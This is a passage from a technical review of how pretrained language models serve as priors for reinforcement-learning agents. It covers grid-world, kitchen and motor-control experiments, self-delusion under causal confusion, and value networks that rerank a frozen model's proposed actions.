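| Mixed tasks, unchanged | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Nouns absent from training | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| Invented nouns and adjectives | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Synonyms for the commands | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| New task: pick up one object, then another | 0.12 | 0.05 |
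| "Go to" task in French | 0.02 | 0.30 |

The paper's results for the invented words are inconsistent. Its main text reports a 13% drop, while its appendix table gives the 0.88 shown here. Either way, the agent handled objects such as a "faze dax" well. It probably didn't need to know what a dax was, because it could match the words in the goal to those in the description.

Replacing the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", cut success by 87%. Flan-T5 had learned these synonyms in pre-training, but reinforcement learning had adjusted the probabilities of particular command words, and the improvement hardly carried over to other words. Carta and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the command vocabulary. When they translated both the commands and the descriptions into French, the agent did far worse than random play, although Flan-T5 can translate simple sentences.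 When they translated only the commands, success was 0.15, still half the random rate. A trained policy can do worse than chance because it can keep repeating one useless command, whereas a random agent eventually tries something else.

They also tested whether the agent needed to practise or could have learned from recordings. They trained one copy of Flan-T5 on the "go to" task by reinforcement learning for 400,000 steps, and trained two others to imitate 400,000 recorded steps. The practising agent reached a success rate of 0.82, compared with 0.69 for the copy that imitated it and 0.73 for the copy that imitated a scripted expert with a perfect record. With invented words, the three scored 0.74, 0.70 and 0.63 respectively. Practice therefore worked better than the same amount of imitation, but there is little evidence that it also made the agent more robust. The practising agent lost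 8 points and the expert's imitator lost 10, a difference smaller than the margin of error of 7 to 8 points on the imitators' scores.

### From grid worlds to kitchens

The commands in the grid world have little everyday meaning, so Tan and colleagues expected a language model to help more with actions such as chopping and serving. They tested this with a method called TWOSOME, training LLaMA-7B with PPO and LoRA. Besides the tomato salad, the agent had to make a tomato and lettuce salad in a kitchen that also had an onion it didn't need. In VirtualHome, one task was to heat a pancake in a microwave. Another was to carry chips and milk to the living room, turn on the television and sit down in front of it. The agent had to put one item down to free a hand for the switch.

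The table shows final success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs. The last column uses the correction for the number of words in a command.

| Task | Small PPO agent | LLaMA-7B, untuned | LLaMA-7B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato salad | 100 | 36 | 100 |
| Tomato and lettuce salad | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Heating a pancake | 100, with mask | 81 | 100 |
| Snacks and television | 33, with mask | 45 | 100 |

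LLaMA learned the best policy for the tomato salad from 10,000 samples and for the harder salad from 80,000. The small PPO agent needed more than 500,000 steps to converge on the harder salad. On the tomato salad, it always served the dish but settled on a policy with a lower total reward.

The untuned model never completed the harder salad. If the only reward had been for serving the dish, the agent might have taken a very long time to succeed even once. But the smaller reward for chopping probably let it learn the recipe in stages.

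In VirtualHome, the small agent learned nothing until Tan and colleagues gave it an action mask, which removes commands unrelated to the task, even though the full lists had only 10 and 17 commands. The mask supplied by hand the knowledge of which actions to ignore, which pre-training had given Flan-T5 in the grid world. Even with the mask, the small agent learned the television task in only one of three runs.

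These comparisons do not isolate pre-training as well as GLAM does, because they include no untrained LLaMA. The two agents also differ in size, design and what they observe. At every step, LLaMA receives a prompt that names the dish and its ingredients, even when the tomato is out of sight. The small agent receives numbers, with unseen objects blanked out. The wording of the prompt also shapes the prior, so some of the saving may come from the prompt writer's knowledge of the recipe.

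The transfer tests used eight tasks that the trained agents had not practised. Four of these replaced the pancake with cheese, a hamburger, apple pie or pizza. The trained agent succeeded every time on these four, while the untuned model succeeded 64% to 85% of the time. The trained agent also succeeded every time at washing a plate and doing laundry, compared with 65% and 35% for the untuned model. These chores follow nearly the same procedure as heating a pancake, with a dishwasher or washing machine in place of the microwave.

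In the last two tests, each agent attempted the other's task. The agent trained on the pancake task completed the television task 97% of the time, and the agent trained on the television task heated the pancake 77% of the time. The paper's baseline scores for the untuned model were 4% on the television task and 66% on the pancake task in the transfer experiment, but 45% and 81% in the main experiment. The television result is a large gain over either baseline, while the pancake result is a modest 11 points above one and 4 points below the other.

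### Fewer steps can still cost more

Tan and colleagues call it a major limitation that fine-tuning a language model takes far more time and computation than training a small PPO agent from scratch. Some of that computation goes into scoring every valid command at every move, which Carta and colleagues spread over several copies of their model running in parallel. Flan-T5 has about 780 times as many parameters as the small agents in Carta and colleagues' experiment, so even if it needs only a sixth of the steps, it does over a hundred times as much arithmetic by a rough count.

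Pre-training can therefore save interaction while increasing computation. Which matters more depends on what a step in the environment costs. Let c be that cost, and let m be the cost of running and training the model for one step. If the language model needs N_L steps and the small agent needs N_S, the language model is cheaper overall when

c > (N_L m_L − N_S m_S) / (N_S − N_L).

Suppose the language model needs 80,000 steps and the small agent 500,000, as in the harder salad task. Suppose also, using invented times, that each step takes the language model one second of computing and the small agent a thousandth of a second. The language model then finishes sooner if a step in the environment takes longer than about 0.19 seconds. A simulated kitchen can run much faster than that, so the small agent would be the better choice there. A robot arm may take several seconds per movement and can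 break things, which makes the extra computation easy to justify. The calculation leaves out pre-training itself, which is reasonable when someone else has already done it and many tasks share the same model.

### Knowledge or general sequence processing?

An untrained network lacks both knowledge of kitchens and word meanings and practice in processing sequences, so GLAM's control cannot separate the effects of the two. Experiments on motor control can, because the agent reads joint angles and velocities instead of words, and knowledge of kitchens and word meanings does not help.

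Shi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-2 this way and called the method LaMo. It learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without any trial and error, so pre-training could only reduce the amount of recorded data it needs. LaMo builds on the Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from a sequence of states, actions and the reward still to be collected. It starts this network with GPT-2's weights and trains a LoRA update, along with new layers that convert the numerical inputs. It also keeps training the model to predict text, to stop it from overfitting to a small dataset.

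LaMo did much better than the ordinary Decision Transformer, especially with little data. With 0.5% of the recordings for a simulated walker, LaMo scored 66.9 and the Decision Transformer scored 16.7, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert 100. But LaMo is also a larger network with a different training method. In an appendix, Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-2's weights with random numbers and left everything else the same. This version scored 57.0 on the walker, so most of the gain there did not come from pre-training. The averages over several tasks and amounts of data are similar.

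| Tasks | Decision Transformer | LaMo with random weights | LaMo with GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare rewards (robot kitchen, reaching) | 23.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| Frequent rewards (simulated running and hopping) | 44.0 | 54.0 | 58.8 |

About two thirds of the improvement remained without pre-training. The language model's weights added about five points in each group, but each result comes from only three training runs.

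Those five points may not come from anything specific to language. *Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared pre-training on Wikipedia text with pre-training on sequences from a random Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chain's 100 symbols were meaningless and unrelated to the control tasks. Averaged over 12 datasets with 20 runs each, the Decision Transformer scored 67.7 without pre-training, 69.9 after Wikipedia and 73.6 after the random chain. Pre-training on the chain also took only 3% as much computation as pre-training on Wikipedia. Making each symbol depend on the previous two or five did not improve the result, and even symbols drawn independently worked at least as well as Wikipedia.

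Pre-training may help through its effect on the network's attention heads, which control how much each earlier item in a sequence affects the output. *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that language pre-training leaves some heads focused on the most recent state, and that fine-tuning cannot easily change this. Such heads help when the agent needs little beyond the latest state, as in running or hopping. In tasks that require a longer memory, the pre-trained network did worse than one trained from scratch. This fits the success of pre-training on the one-step chain, but it does not explain why pre-training on independent symbols helps, since the latest symbol does not help predict the next.

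Results on new tasks are also mixed. *Pre-trained Language Models Improve the Few-shot Prompt Ability of Decision Transformer* (Yang and Xu, 2024) introduces LPDT, a method that starts from DistilGPT2, a language model with 82 million parameters. At test time, the agent sees a five-step excerpt from a recorded trajectory, which indicates the task. The full method includes a training term that helps the network tell tasks apart. To show the effect of starting from a language model more clearly, the table compares LPDT without this term to Prompt-DT, the same approach without a language model. Higher scores are better in every row, including the one with negative scores.

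| Task | Prompt-DT, all data | Language start, all data | Prompt-DT, 10% of data | Language start, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, direction | 933.9 | 944.3 | 890.4 | 927.8 |
| Cheetah, speed | −34.7 | −36.2 | −42.5 | −37.3 |
| Ant, direction | 396.1 | 361.0 | 361.1 | 353.6 |
| Robot arm, reaching | 692.3 | 431.9 | 601.6 | 446.0 |
| Robot arm, pick and place | 3,773.8 | 3,700.3 | 3,062.7 | 3,555.5 |

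Starting from language pre-training won on one task out of five with all the data and on three out of five with a tenth of it. Language pre-training seems to substitute for data, and it becomes unnecessary, and sometimes harmful, once there is enough. Even the wins need careful interpretation. The cheetah direction task has only two directions, and both appear in training, so it does not test transfer to a new task. Yang and Xu also did not try random weights in the same network, a control that accounted for most of LaMo's gain.

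There is therefore little reason to think that a language model's knowledge of the world helps with motor control. This conclusion doesn't extend to text environments, because a random Markov chain cannot teach an agent that "sleep" won't bring it closer to a green ball, and the test with useless commands showed that this kind of knowledge saves a lot of exploration. A version of GLAM with a network pre-trained on scrambled text or a random chain is still missing, and would show how much of the saving in a text environment also comes from general sequence processing.

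### More recent comparisons

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the acting network itself has to be pre-trained on general text by training networks of up to 50 million parameters from random weights. A large language model first performed each task, and the small network learned to reproduce the large model's successful trajectories before practising with PPO. In Crafter, a survival game with 22 possible achievements, an agent with about 5 million parameters overtook the large model's 12 achievements per episode after 4 to 6 million steps of practice. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the best run completed 67.2% of purchases, just short of the large model's 70%.

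So the agent did not need general pre-training, but it did need the knowledge contained in a large number of demonstrations. In a version of ALFWorld where the agent must ask about missing details, a network with about 10 million parameters succeeded in 7.5% of tasks after training on 8,020 recorded steps and in 67.2% after training on the largest set, about 63,000 steps. The large model had to act in the environment to produce these recordings, and the model that demonstrated shopping had already been trained with reinforcement learning in the shop. A fair count of interaction would include all of this. The approach clearly saves computation when the finished agent runs.

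A better start also does not guarantee the fastest learning. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied large models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. One version began PPO after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. It started far ahead of plain PPO and was still ahead after a million steps, but by then two versions that used offline supervision to guide the reinforcement learning itself had overtaken it. The fine-tuned version was weakest in tests that required different movements, possibly because it had fitted the demonstrated ones too closely.

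Sorokin and colleagues cite two other studies from 2026 that support the view that the benefit of pre-training depends on the type of task. *Odysseus* reports that pre-training on images and text improved sample efficiency. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill found that specialised reinforcement-learning methods can outperform language-model policies in low-level control.

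## Why do a language model's expectations fail to match the task?

Before training, LLaMA-7B never completed the tomato and lettuce salad, although the dish is ordinary. Tan and colleagues give two examples of how a language model can fail at this kitchen task. It may keep trying to get cucumber and pepper, which are common in salads, when the kitchen stocks only tomato, lettuce and onion. It may also keep trying to put the lettuce on the board that already holds the tomato, although each board holds only one item.

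Tan and colleagues give no rates for these errors. The cucumber error, at least, cannot explain LLaMA's result of zero, because their agent chose from a list of valid commands.

The two mistakes also differ in what information the model had. If the prompt lists the ingredients, reaching for cucumber contradicts it. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) classes such an action as hallucinated, meaning it is based on made-up or misread information. If the model hasn't been told about the board's limit, trying the lettuce there is a reasonable mistake, and the agent can learn the rule only from the result.

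### Plans that make sense but cannot run

Huang and colleagues measured an early form of the cucumber problem. They asked models to plan 88 household tasks, with one worked example in the prompt. Ten people judged whether each plan would complete its task, and the researchers checked which plans VirtualHome could execute.

| Planner | Executable (%) | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 39 | 29 |
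| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 8 | 78 |
| GPT-3, steps mapped to allowed actions | 73 | 66 |
| People | 100 | 70 |

The judges rated GPT-3's plans above the human ones, yet VirtualHome could run only 8% of GPT-3's plans. The human plans were at a disadvantage in the ratings because people had to write them in an interface that allowed only VirtualHome's actions, which cannot fully express every task. A larger share of GPT-2's plans could run, but most of those repeated the example from the prompt regardless of the task.

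When asked to order a pizza, a language model may plan to find a pizza shop online and check out a shopping cart, as people do. The closest plan in VirtualHome is to walk to a computer, switch it on and type. Some plans mapped to VirtualHome's actions ended early because no action was close enough to the next step.

Offering the model only executable actions removes this error but not others. In *Large Language Models as Common-Sense Heuristics* (Borro, Riddle and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o-mini picked every step from the actions that the paper's version of VirtualHome would accept at that moment. Its plans always ran, but it completed only 41% of attempts at ten household tasks, or 69% when it first drafted a rough plan in the simulator's own command language. *GameWorld* (2026) reports that when agents write their commands freely, weaker models are more likely to forget which actions exist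 during long interactions.

An action on the list can also be useless in the current situation. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) describes a Minecraft planner that sent its agent to gather wood in a desert without trees, where it searched until time ran out. The planner also instructed the agent to mine stone with bare hands, although the game requires at least a wooden pickaxe. The agent completed every simple task but only 10% of the difficult ones.

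### The usual goal in place of the stated one

Even when a prompt states an unusual goal, a model may act as if the usual one applied. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested this with finished positions from four board games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. Fourteen models that accept images and text had to name the winner or the loser, under either the normal rule or a reversed one, such as one where three in a row loses.

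| Wording of the prompt | Normal rule (% correct) | Reversed rule (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| "Winner" and "loser" | 67.1 | 52.5 |
| Nonsense tags "KAP" and "POM" | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| The same tags, with KAP defined as the favourable outcome | 66.2 | 53.5 |
| Direct questions about the board | 71.0 | 68.8 |

Molmo2-4B scored only 34.1% under reversed rules, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have applied the normal rule. The models could read the boards about equally well in both conditions, as the last row shows. The nonsense tags nearly eliminated the gap between the conditions, but the gap returned when the tags were defined as winning and losing, so the idea of winning evidently led the models to pursue the usual goal.

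Reasoning step by step raised accuracy to 85.0% under normal rules and 74.1% under reversed ones, narrowing the gap to 10.9 percentage points. The models in this test are older than the best current ones, and they only judged finished games. But an agent that cannot tell who has won a reversed game is unlikely to play it well.

### Wording that makes no difference to the result

In the salad kitchen, "pick up tomato" and "pick up the tomato" would have the same effect. Tan and colleagues found that leaving out "the" makes "tomato" extremely improbable, because well-edited text rarely omits it. Repeating a noun in the description of the room raises the probability of commands that contain it. The score of a command therefore depends partly on how natural the sentence is, which makes no difference to what the command does in the kitchen.

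The order of a list can matter in the same way. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a game in which the agent must work out a king's tastes from the dishes he accepts and rejects. In three separate episodes of one run, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets, although the king had rejected some dishes in that position and accepted others.

Models that reason before acting can be much less sensitive to wording. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers from 6 to 14, and the first to hold three that add up to 30 wins. The numbers fit onto a three-by-three grid whose lines all sum to 30, so every position has a counterpart in tic-tac-toe. Four of six small and medium-sized models chose optimal moves at least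 as often as in the ordinary game. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rate of optimal moves rose from 95.6% to 99.1%, although its reasoning summaries named tic-tac-toe only a quarter of the time. The other two models did worse: GPT-5 nano fell from 88.0% to 78.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B from 90.1% to 77.9%.

Tan and colleagues read LLaMA's probabilities directly, without having it reason first, which probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning can also make an agent more dependent on particular wording, as discussed in the section on task reward.

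### What training on text leaves out

These mismatches would remain even if a model predicted text perfectly. Suppose 70% of cooks in the training text put the lettuce next to the tomato. The model minimizes cross-entropy by giving that continuation a probability of 0.70. This objective does not measure whether the action succeeds, so the model can predict what cooks do exactly and still be wrong about where the lettuce should go in a particular kitchen.

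Writers also leave out what they expect readers to know. Huang and colleagues note that written instructions may omit opening the fridge before taking something from it. If a plan skips that step, a simulator rejects the next command. GPT-2's whole plan for going to sleep was "Go to bed". Human judges sometimes accepted such plans, probably because they filled in the missing steps themselves, so human ratings of written plans can hide this problem.

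An agent could in principle discover the missing rules by experiment, but *TALES* (2025) found that even the best agents it tested failed to infer ALFWorld's unstated rules. Most worked out that they had to walk to a container before using it, but only after calling up the game's help text. A later section covers how training can improve such experiments.

### When an agent takes its own choice as evidence

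A model trained on text has learned only from actions that other people chose. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can mislead the model once it starts choosing its own.

Suppose one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns to predict recordings of the expert. The model then has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It reasonably picks each box with probability 1/2. But if it picks box 1, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the true chance is still 1/2, because in the recordings the expert opened box 1 only when the prize was there. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

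The expert's choice was evidence about the boxes because it depended on knowing where the prize was. The model's choice did not depend on that. Causal theory treats such a choice as an intervention, written do(a). Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows. The mistaken update is

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a),

and the correct one is

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

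They differ only in the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen a if θ were true.

This factor can outweigh real feedback. In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a slot machine has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fallible expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The failure should cut the odds that lever 3 is the best, compared with any other lever, to a third. But if the model treats its own pull as the expert's, the pull also multiplies those odds by six, so a failed pull doubles them overall. The table continues the calculation.

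| Failed pulls of lever 3 | Probability that lever 3 is best, mistaken update | Probability that lever 3 is best, correct update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

After three failures, the deluded model pulls lever 3 again with 43% probability, compared with about 10% under the correct update. Ortega and colleagues simulated three runs of 20 pulls with each update, making lever 1 the best. Under the mistaken update, the model pulled lever 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds in one run, settled on lever 2 in another, and found lever 1 in the third. Under the correct update, it was mostly pulling lever 1 by the end of all three runs.

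The same could happen to a household agent. In a story, a character who goes straight to the third cupboard for a mug usually knows the mug is there. A model that has guessed the third cupboard may then treat its own command as evidence that the mug is there. Collecting more stories does not help, because their characters also acted on knowledge the model lacks. One remedy Ortega and colleagues propose is to let the model act during training and have an expert say what the right action would have been at each point.

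Self-delusion disappears if the observations reveal the hidden fact, as when an agent looks into a cupboard and sees that it is empty, and it is small if the observations are informative enough. The argument also concerns models trained only to predict, but developers now train many agents on the results of their own actions. It is unclear how much self-delusion remains in those agents. *STT-Arena* (2026) found that agents often stick to their first plan after the environment changes, repeating the same tool calls with similar arguments. Self-delusion would produce this behaviour, but so would ignoring new observations. A direct test would show a model the same history twice, once with the actions labelled as an informed expert's and once with them labelled as random, and check whether its predictions differ as they should.

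### How current models cope with unfamiliar rules

Researchers have built environments that deliberately violate ordinary expectations. In Mars, a survival game that *WALL-E 2.0* (2025) describes, building a table may require two diamonds. In one of the 20 text games of Li and colleagues, stealing a coworker's lunch leads to promotion and working hard does not. The agent has to discover such rules over five or ten episodes, without any change to its weights. The scores below are scaled so that 100 is a reference result for each game, usually the best possible one.

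| Player | Best episode | Average episode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 |
| Average student | 43.6 | 31.2 |

Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that let a model run commands and keep files. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any agent, though these humans were the students with the highest peak out of 21 to 30 in each game. The strongest agents did better than these students in an average episode, and far better than the average student, who had no code to help. So good current agents can learn many rules that contradict common sense. The benchmark does not measure how much wrong expectations lowered the agents' performance, because it has no version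 of the same games with ordinary rules.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) do include such a control in *SciGame*. They gave models measurements from a simulated physical system and asked for the law behind them. Some systems followed a known historical law, and others an altered version, such as one with a different exponent. With four measurements, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula for 66.7% of the known laws and none of the altered ones. In a second task, the prompt included both formulas and the model had to work out which one applied. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 88.3% of the altered laws in this task.

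Unfamiliarity may not explain all of this gap, since an altered law can be more complicated and four measurements may not be enough to determine it. For laws from papers published in 2026, which the models are unlikely to have seen, the exact-formula rates were closer, at 20.8% for the real laws and 9.7% for the altered ones. Exact recovery is also a strict test. With eight measurements, GPT-6 Astra predicted 65.3% of the altered recent systems within the allowed error, whether or not it found the formula.

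Failures of this kind can also disappear within a few model generations. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small games without instructions. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Both models often mistook an unfamiliar game for a famous one, and GPT-5.5 played a game about key combinations as if it were Breakout. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newer model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning. In the second setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. These games are unfamiliar but mostly don't contradict everyday knowledge, so they test something slightly different from tasks that do, such as one where stealing a lunch earns a promotion.

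### Three errors that need different remedies

When an agent keeps choosing the wrong action, its prior may give the right action almost no probability, or a fair probability but less than it gives another action. The prior may instead be overconfident, for example assigning 99% probability to an action in situations where that action is right only 60% of the time.

The rule for combining a prior with experience shows why the difference matters. Since the policy is proportional to prior × exp(Q/α), the right action overtakes the usual one when

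Q(right) − Q(usual) > α × log( prior(usual) / prior(right) ).

| Prior of the usual action | Prior of the right action | Advantage in value needed at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.3 |
| almost 1 | 0.000001 | 6.9 |

If values lie between 0 and 1, experience can reverse the order only in the first row. Reweighting the model's proposals by their estimated value, which the next section covers, suits that case. If the model never proposes the right action, someone has to list it in the prompt, rename it or demonstrate it, or else make the agent try actions outside its prior.

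Repeated sampling helps to tell these two errors apart. When the prompt in Che and colleagues' experiment listed the allowed actions, 64 attempts solved far more ALFWorld tasks than a single attempt did, so in many tasks the model could produce the right behaviour but gave it too little probability. Without the list, even 64 attempts solved almost none, and supplying the list fixed this. Zhao and colleagues used another test, offering the right answer as an option. GPT-6 Astra usually chose the altered law once the prompt contained it, so its main difficulty was proposing it.

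Neither test detects overconfidence, which concerns the size of the probabilities. Detecting it requires comparing the probabilities of chosen actions with how often actions given similar probabilities turn out to be right. One remedy is to flatten the prior. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling turns 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.91 and 0.09, so the agent tries the alternative about once in 11 choices instead of once in 100. Flattening keeps the actions in the same order, so to correct a wrong ranking the agent must also receive feedback and use it.

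ARC Prize's replays suggest what overconfidence looks like, although they do not measure it. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game and act on it with confidence. GPT-5.5 sometimes described the correct mechanism, then moved on to other theories without using it. Both scored close to zero, but more doubt might have helped Opus 4.7 and would probably have hurt GPT-5.5. An agent's own experience can also make it overconfident. In a gem-making game from Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 saw one combination fail, concluded that it should "never combine tier-3 gems", and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of a possible 791 points.

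Some failures come from not looking far enough ahead rather than from wrong expectations. In another of these games, Opus 5 correctly stated which guests could not stay in which rooms of a haunted inn, then filled the rooms in a way that left no safe one for the last guest. Rada and Lisý found that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games of ordinary Connect Four against a search program, although the rules are familiar and the prompt stated them. A more accurate prior over single actions may not fix such failures.

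## Can a poor prior be corrected without retraining the model?

An engineer can keep the language model's weights unchanged and train a second, much smaller network to score the actions it suggests. The agent then follows the scores, even when the language model assigns a higher probability to a different action.

Some evidence suggests that models contain better judgements than their choices show. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a linear readout to predict from a model's internal activity which available action was better, testing three models in a small maze and in WebShop. In 40% to 44% of the WebShop states, the readout was right and the model's choice was wrong, while the reverse happened in only 8% to 13%. Using the readout to steer the internal activity of a model with 32 billion parameters raised its average WebShop reward from 0.358 to 0.452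 without changing its weights. Training the readout required action values, which came from the maze's map or from repeated simulated shopping.

### Weighing suggestions by feasibility

SayCan, an early system of this kind, runs on the kitchen robot of Ahn and colleagues. It multiplies the probability that the language model assigns to each skill by the skill's estimated chance of success. The estimates come from reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for completing a skill and 0 otherwise, so a skill's expected reward equals its chance of success. If there is no apple in view, "pick up the apple" gets a low score however natural it sounds as the next step.

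The researchers tested the system with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model, on 101 instructions. Human raters judged 84% of its plans correct, compared with 67% when it ignored the success estimates. The gain was largest on 11 instructions where the right plan depended on the current state of the robot and the kitchen. The system planned seven of these correctly with the estimates and two without them. The robot completed 74% of all the instructions in the practice kitchen.

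A feasibility estimate would rule out putting lettuce on a full cutting board. It can't stop the robot from fetching an apple for someone who asked for any snack except an apple, because fetching an apple is easy. Ahn and colleagues report that the system struggled with requests containing negation, and they attribute 65% of its errors overall to the language model. It handled negation better when the model first wrote an explanation of the request. To correct feasible but useless choices more generally, the agent needs a score for progress on the task.

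### Learning the score from experience

Yan and colleagues learn such a score while the language model stays frozen. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. The language model reads the situation and the list of allowed actions, then writes k replies. Simple rules turn each reply into an action.
2. A value network gives each proposed action a score Q(s,a).
3. The agent picks one proposal with probability proportional to exp(Q/α).
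4. The agent stores the result and uses it to improve the value network.

The prior's probabilities enter through the sampling, not the third step, because an action that the model proposes four times is counted four times. In the earlier lettuce example, suppose four of five proposals put the lettuce next to the tomato (value 0) and one uses the other board (value 1). At α = 0.5, the agent chooses the other board with probability e²/(4 + e²), or 65%.

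With only five proposals, this procedure behaves more like a filter than like the prior-times-value rule, especially at the α used in the experiments (0.01 in ALFWorld and 0.1 in the kitchen). At 0.01, a difference of 0.1 in value changes the odds by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the agent almost always takes the proposal with the highest value. The prior can still hurt, mainly by leaving out the right action.

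An action with probability p appears at least once among k independent proposals with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Prior probability of the action | 1 proposal | 5 proposals | 10 proposals | 15 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 76% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 23% | 40% | 54% |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The value network learns by Q-learning, which moves the score of each action towards a target:

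target = r + γ max Q(s′,a′).

The immediate reward is r, the next state is s′, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all allowed actions in the next state. Yan and colleagues take it only over the actions the language model proposes for that state, so errors in the scores of implausible actions cannot distort the target.

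The value network takes little compute to train. A frozen copy of BERT, a small language model from 2018, turns the text of a state and an action into numbers, and training adjusts only three layers on top. In the tomato task, the 7B model was evidently more useful for proposing actions than for encoding text. An agent that used it to encode the text and chose among all actions learned more slowly and took 75 minutes to train, compared with 14 minutes for the agent that used its proposals.

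### Why more proposals help, then hurt

For ALFWorld, Yan and colleagues trained one value network during play and another on about 6,600 recorded steps, both with five proposals from Qwen-1.5 7B. They then varied the number of proposals. A single proposal leaves nothing to choose between, so the first column gives the language model's own success rate.

| Value network and tasks | 1 proposal | 5 proposals | 10 proposals | 15 proposals |
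|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in play, training tasks | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Learned in play, new tasks | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Learned from recordings, training tasks | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Learned from recordings, new tasks | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Success rises at first because a longer shortlist is more likely to contain the right action. Yan and colleagues suggest that it later falls because the extra proposals include actions that the value network rarely or never saw in training and may score inaccurately. Because the agent picks the highest-scoring action, one falsely high score can mislead it. If each unfamiliar action had an independent 5% chance of such a score, the chance of at least one would be 5% with one unfamiliar action and about 40% with ten.

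The fall from 0.77 to 0.65 is only about three of the 28 training tasks. But the researchers also tried four other language models with the same two value networks, and raising the number of proposals from 10 to 15 lowered success in nine of the ten combinations on the training tasks, but in only three on new tasks. Perhaps nearly everything in a new task is unfamiliar to the value network, so a few more unusual proposals make little difference.

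The value network, trained through play on the larger model's proposals, also helped a smaller model. Qwen-1.5 4B never succeeded alone, but it completed 35% of the training tasks when it proposed five actions and the network scored them. The small model could evidently suggest the right actions but not pick them out.

Later systems guard against bad scores more directly. A robotics paper also called *Look Before You Leap* trains several value networks and subtracts a penalty where they disagree, which tends to happen with unfamiliar actions. It also adds a term for the proposal's prior probability, so a less likely proposal needs a higher score to be chosen. Similarly, *Bel* (2026), which covers agents that operate a screen or point a robot, replaces the frozen model's default action only when an alternative scores higher.

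*PriorZero* (2026) replaces the one-step choice with a tree search, which simulates possible futures before acting. The language model influences only the immediate move, because a learned model of the environment represents later states as lists of numbers, and turning these into text for the language model would introduce errors.

### Does a shortlist limit the final result?

If the best action is never on the shortlist, the agent can't take it or learn the full value of the states that lead to it, because the learning target excludes that action too. One would therefore expect a shortlist to help early in training and perhaps hurt later, once an agent with access to every action has enough data to do better.

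Yan and colleagues tested several amounts of recorded transitions (single steps with their outcomes) on the tomato and lettuce salad task, with no further practice. A 14B model generated the proposals. Chopping both ingredients earns 0.4 and serving the dish earns another 1, minus small penalties for time.

| Recorded transitions (approximate) | Reward with five proposals | Reward with all actions |
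|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.32 |
| 4,000 | 1.19 | 0.32 |
| 8,000 | not reported | 0.32 |
| 12,000 | not reported | 0.32 |
| 24,000 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

In its first 12,000 transitions, the agent with all actions learned to chop but not to serve. The agent with proposals served the salad fairly often after 1,000 transitions. If a failed attempt earns 0.32 and a successful one earns 1.33, an average of 1.01 means that about 68% of attempts succeeded.

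Yan and colleagues conclude that the prior cut the data requirement by at least 90%. That holds for learning to serve the dish with some reliability, but not for reaching the best performance, which both agents showed only with 24,000 transitions. The share of examples that the paper labels good also falls from 48% in the smallest dataset to 30% in the largest, so the datasets differ in more than size.

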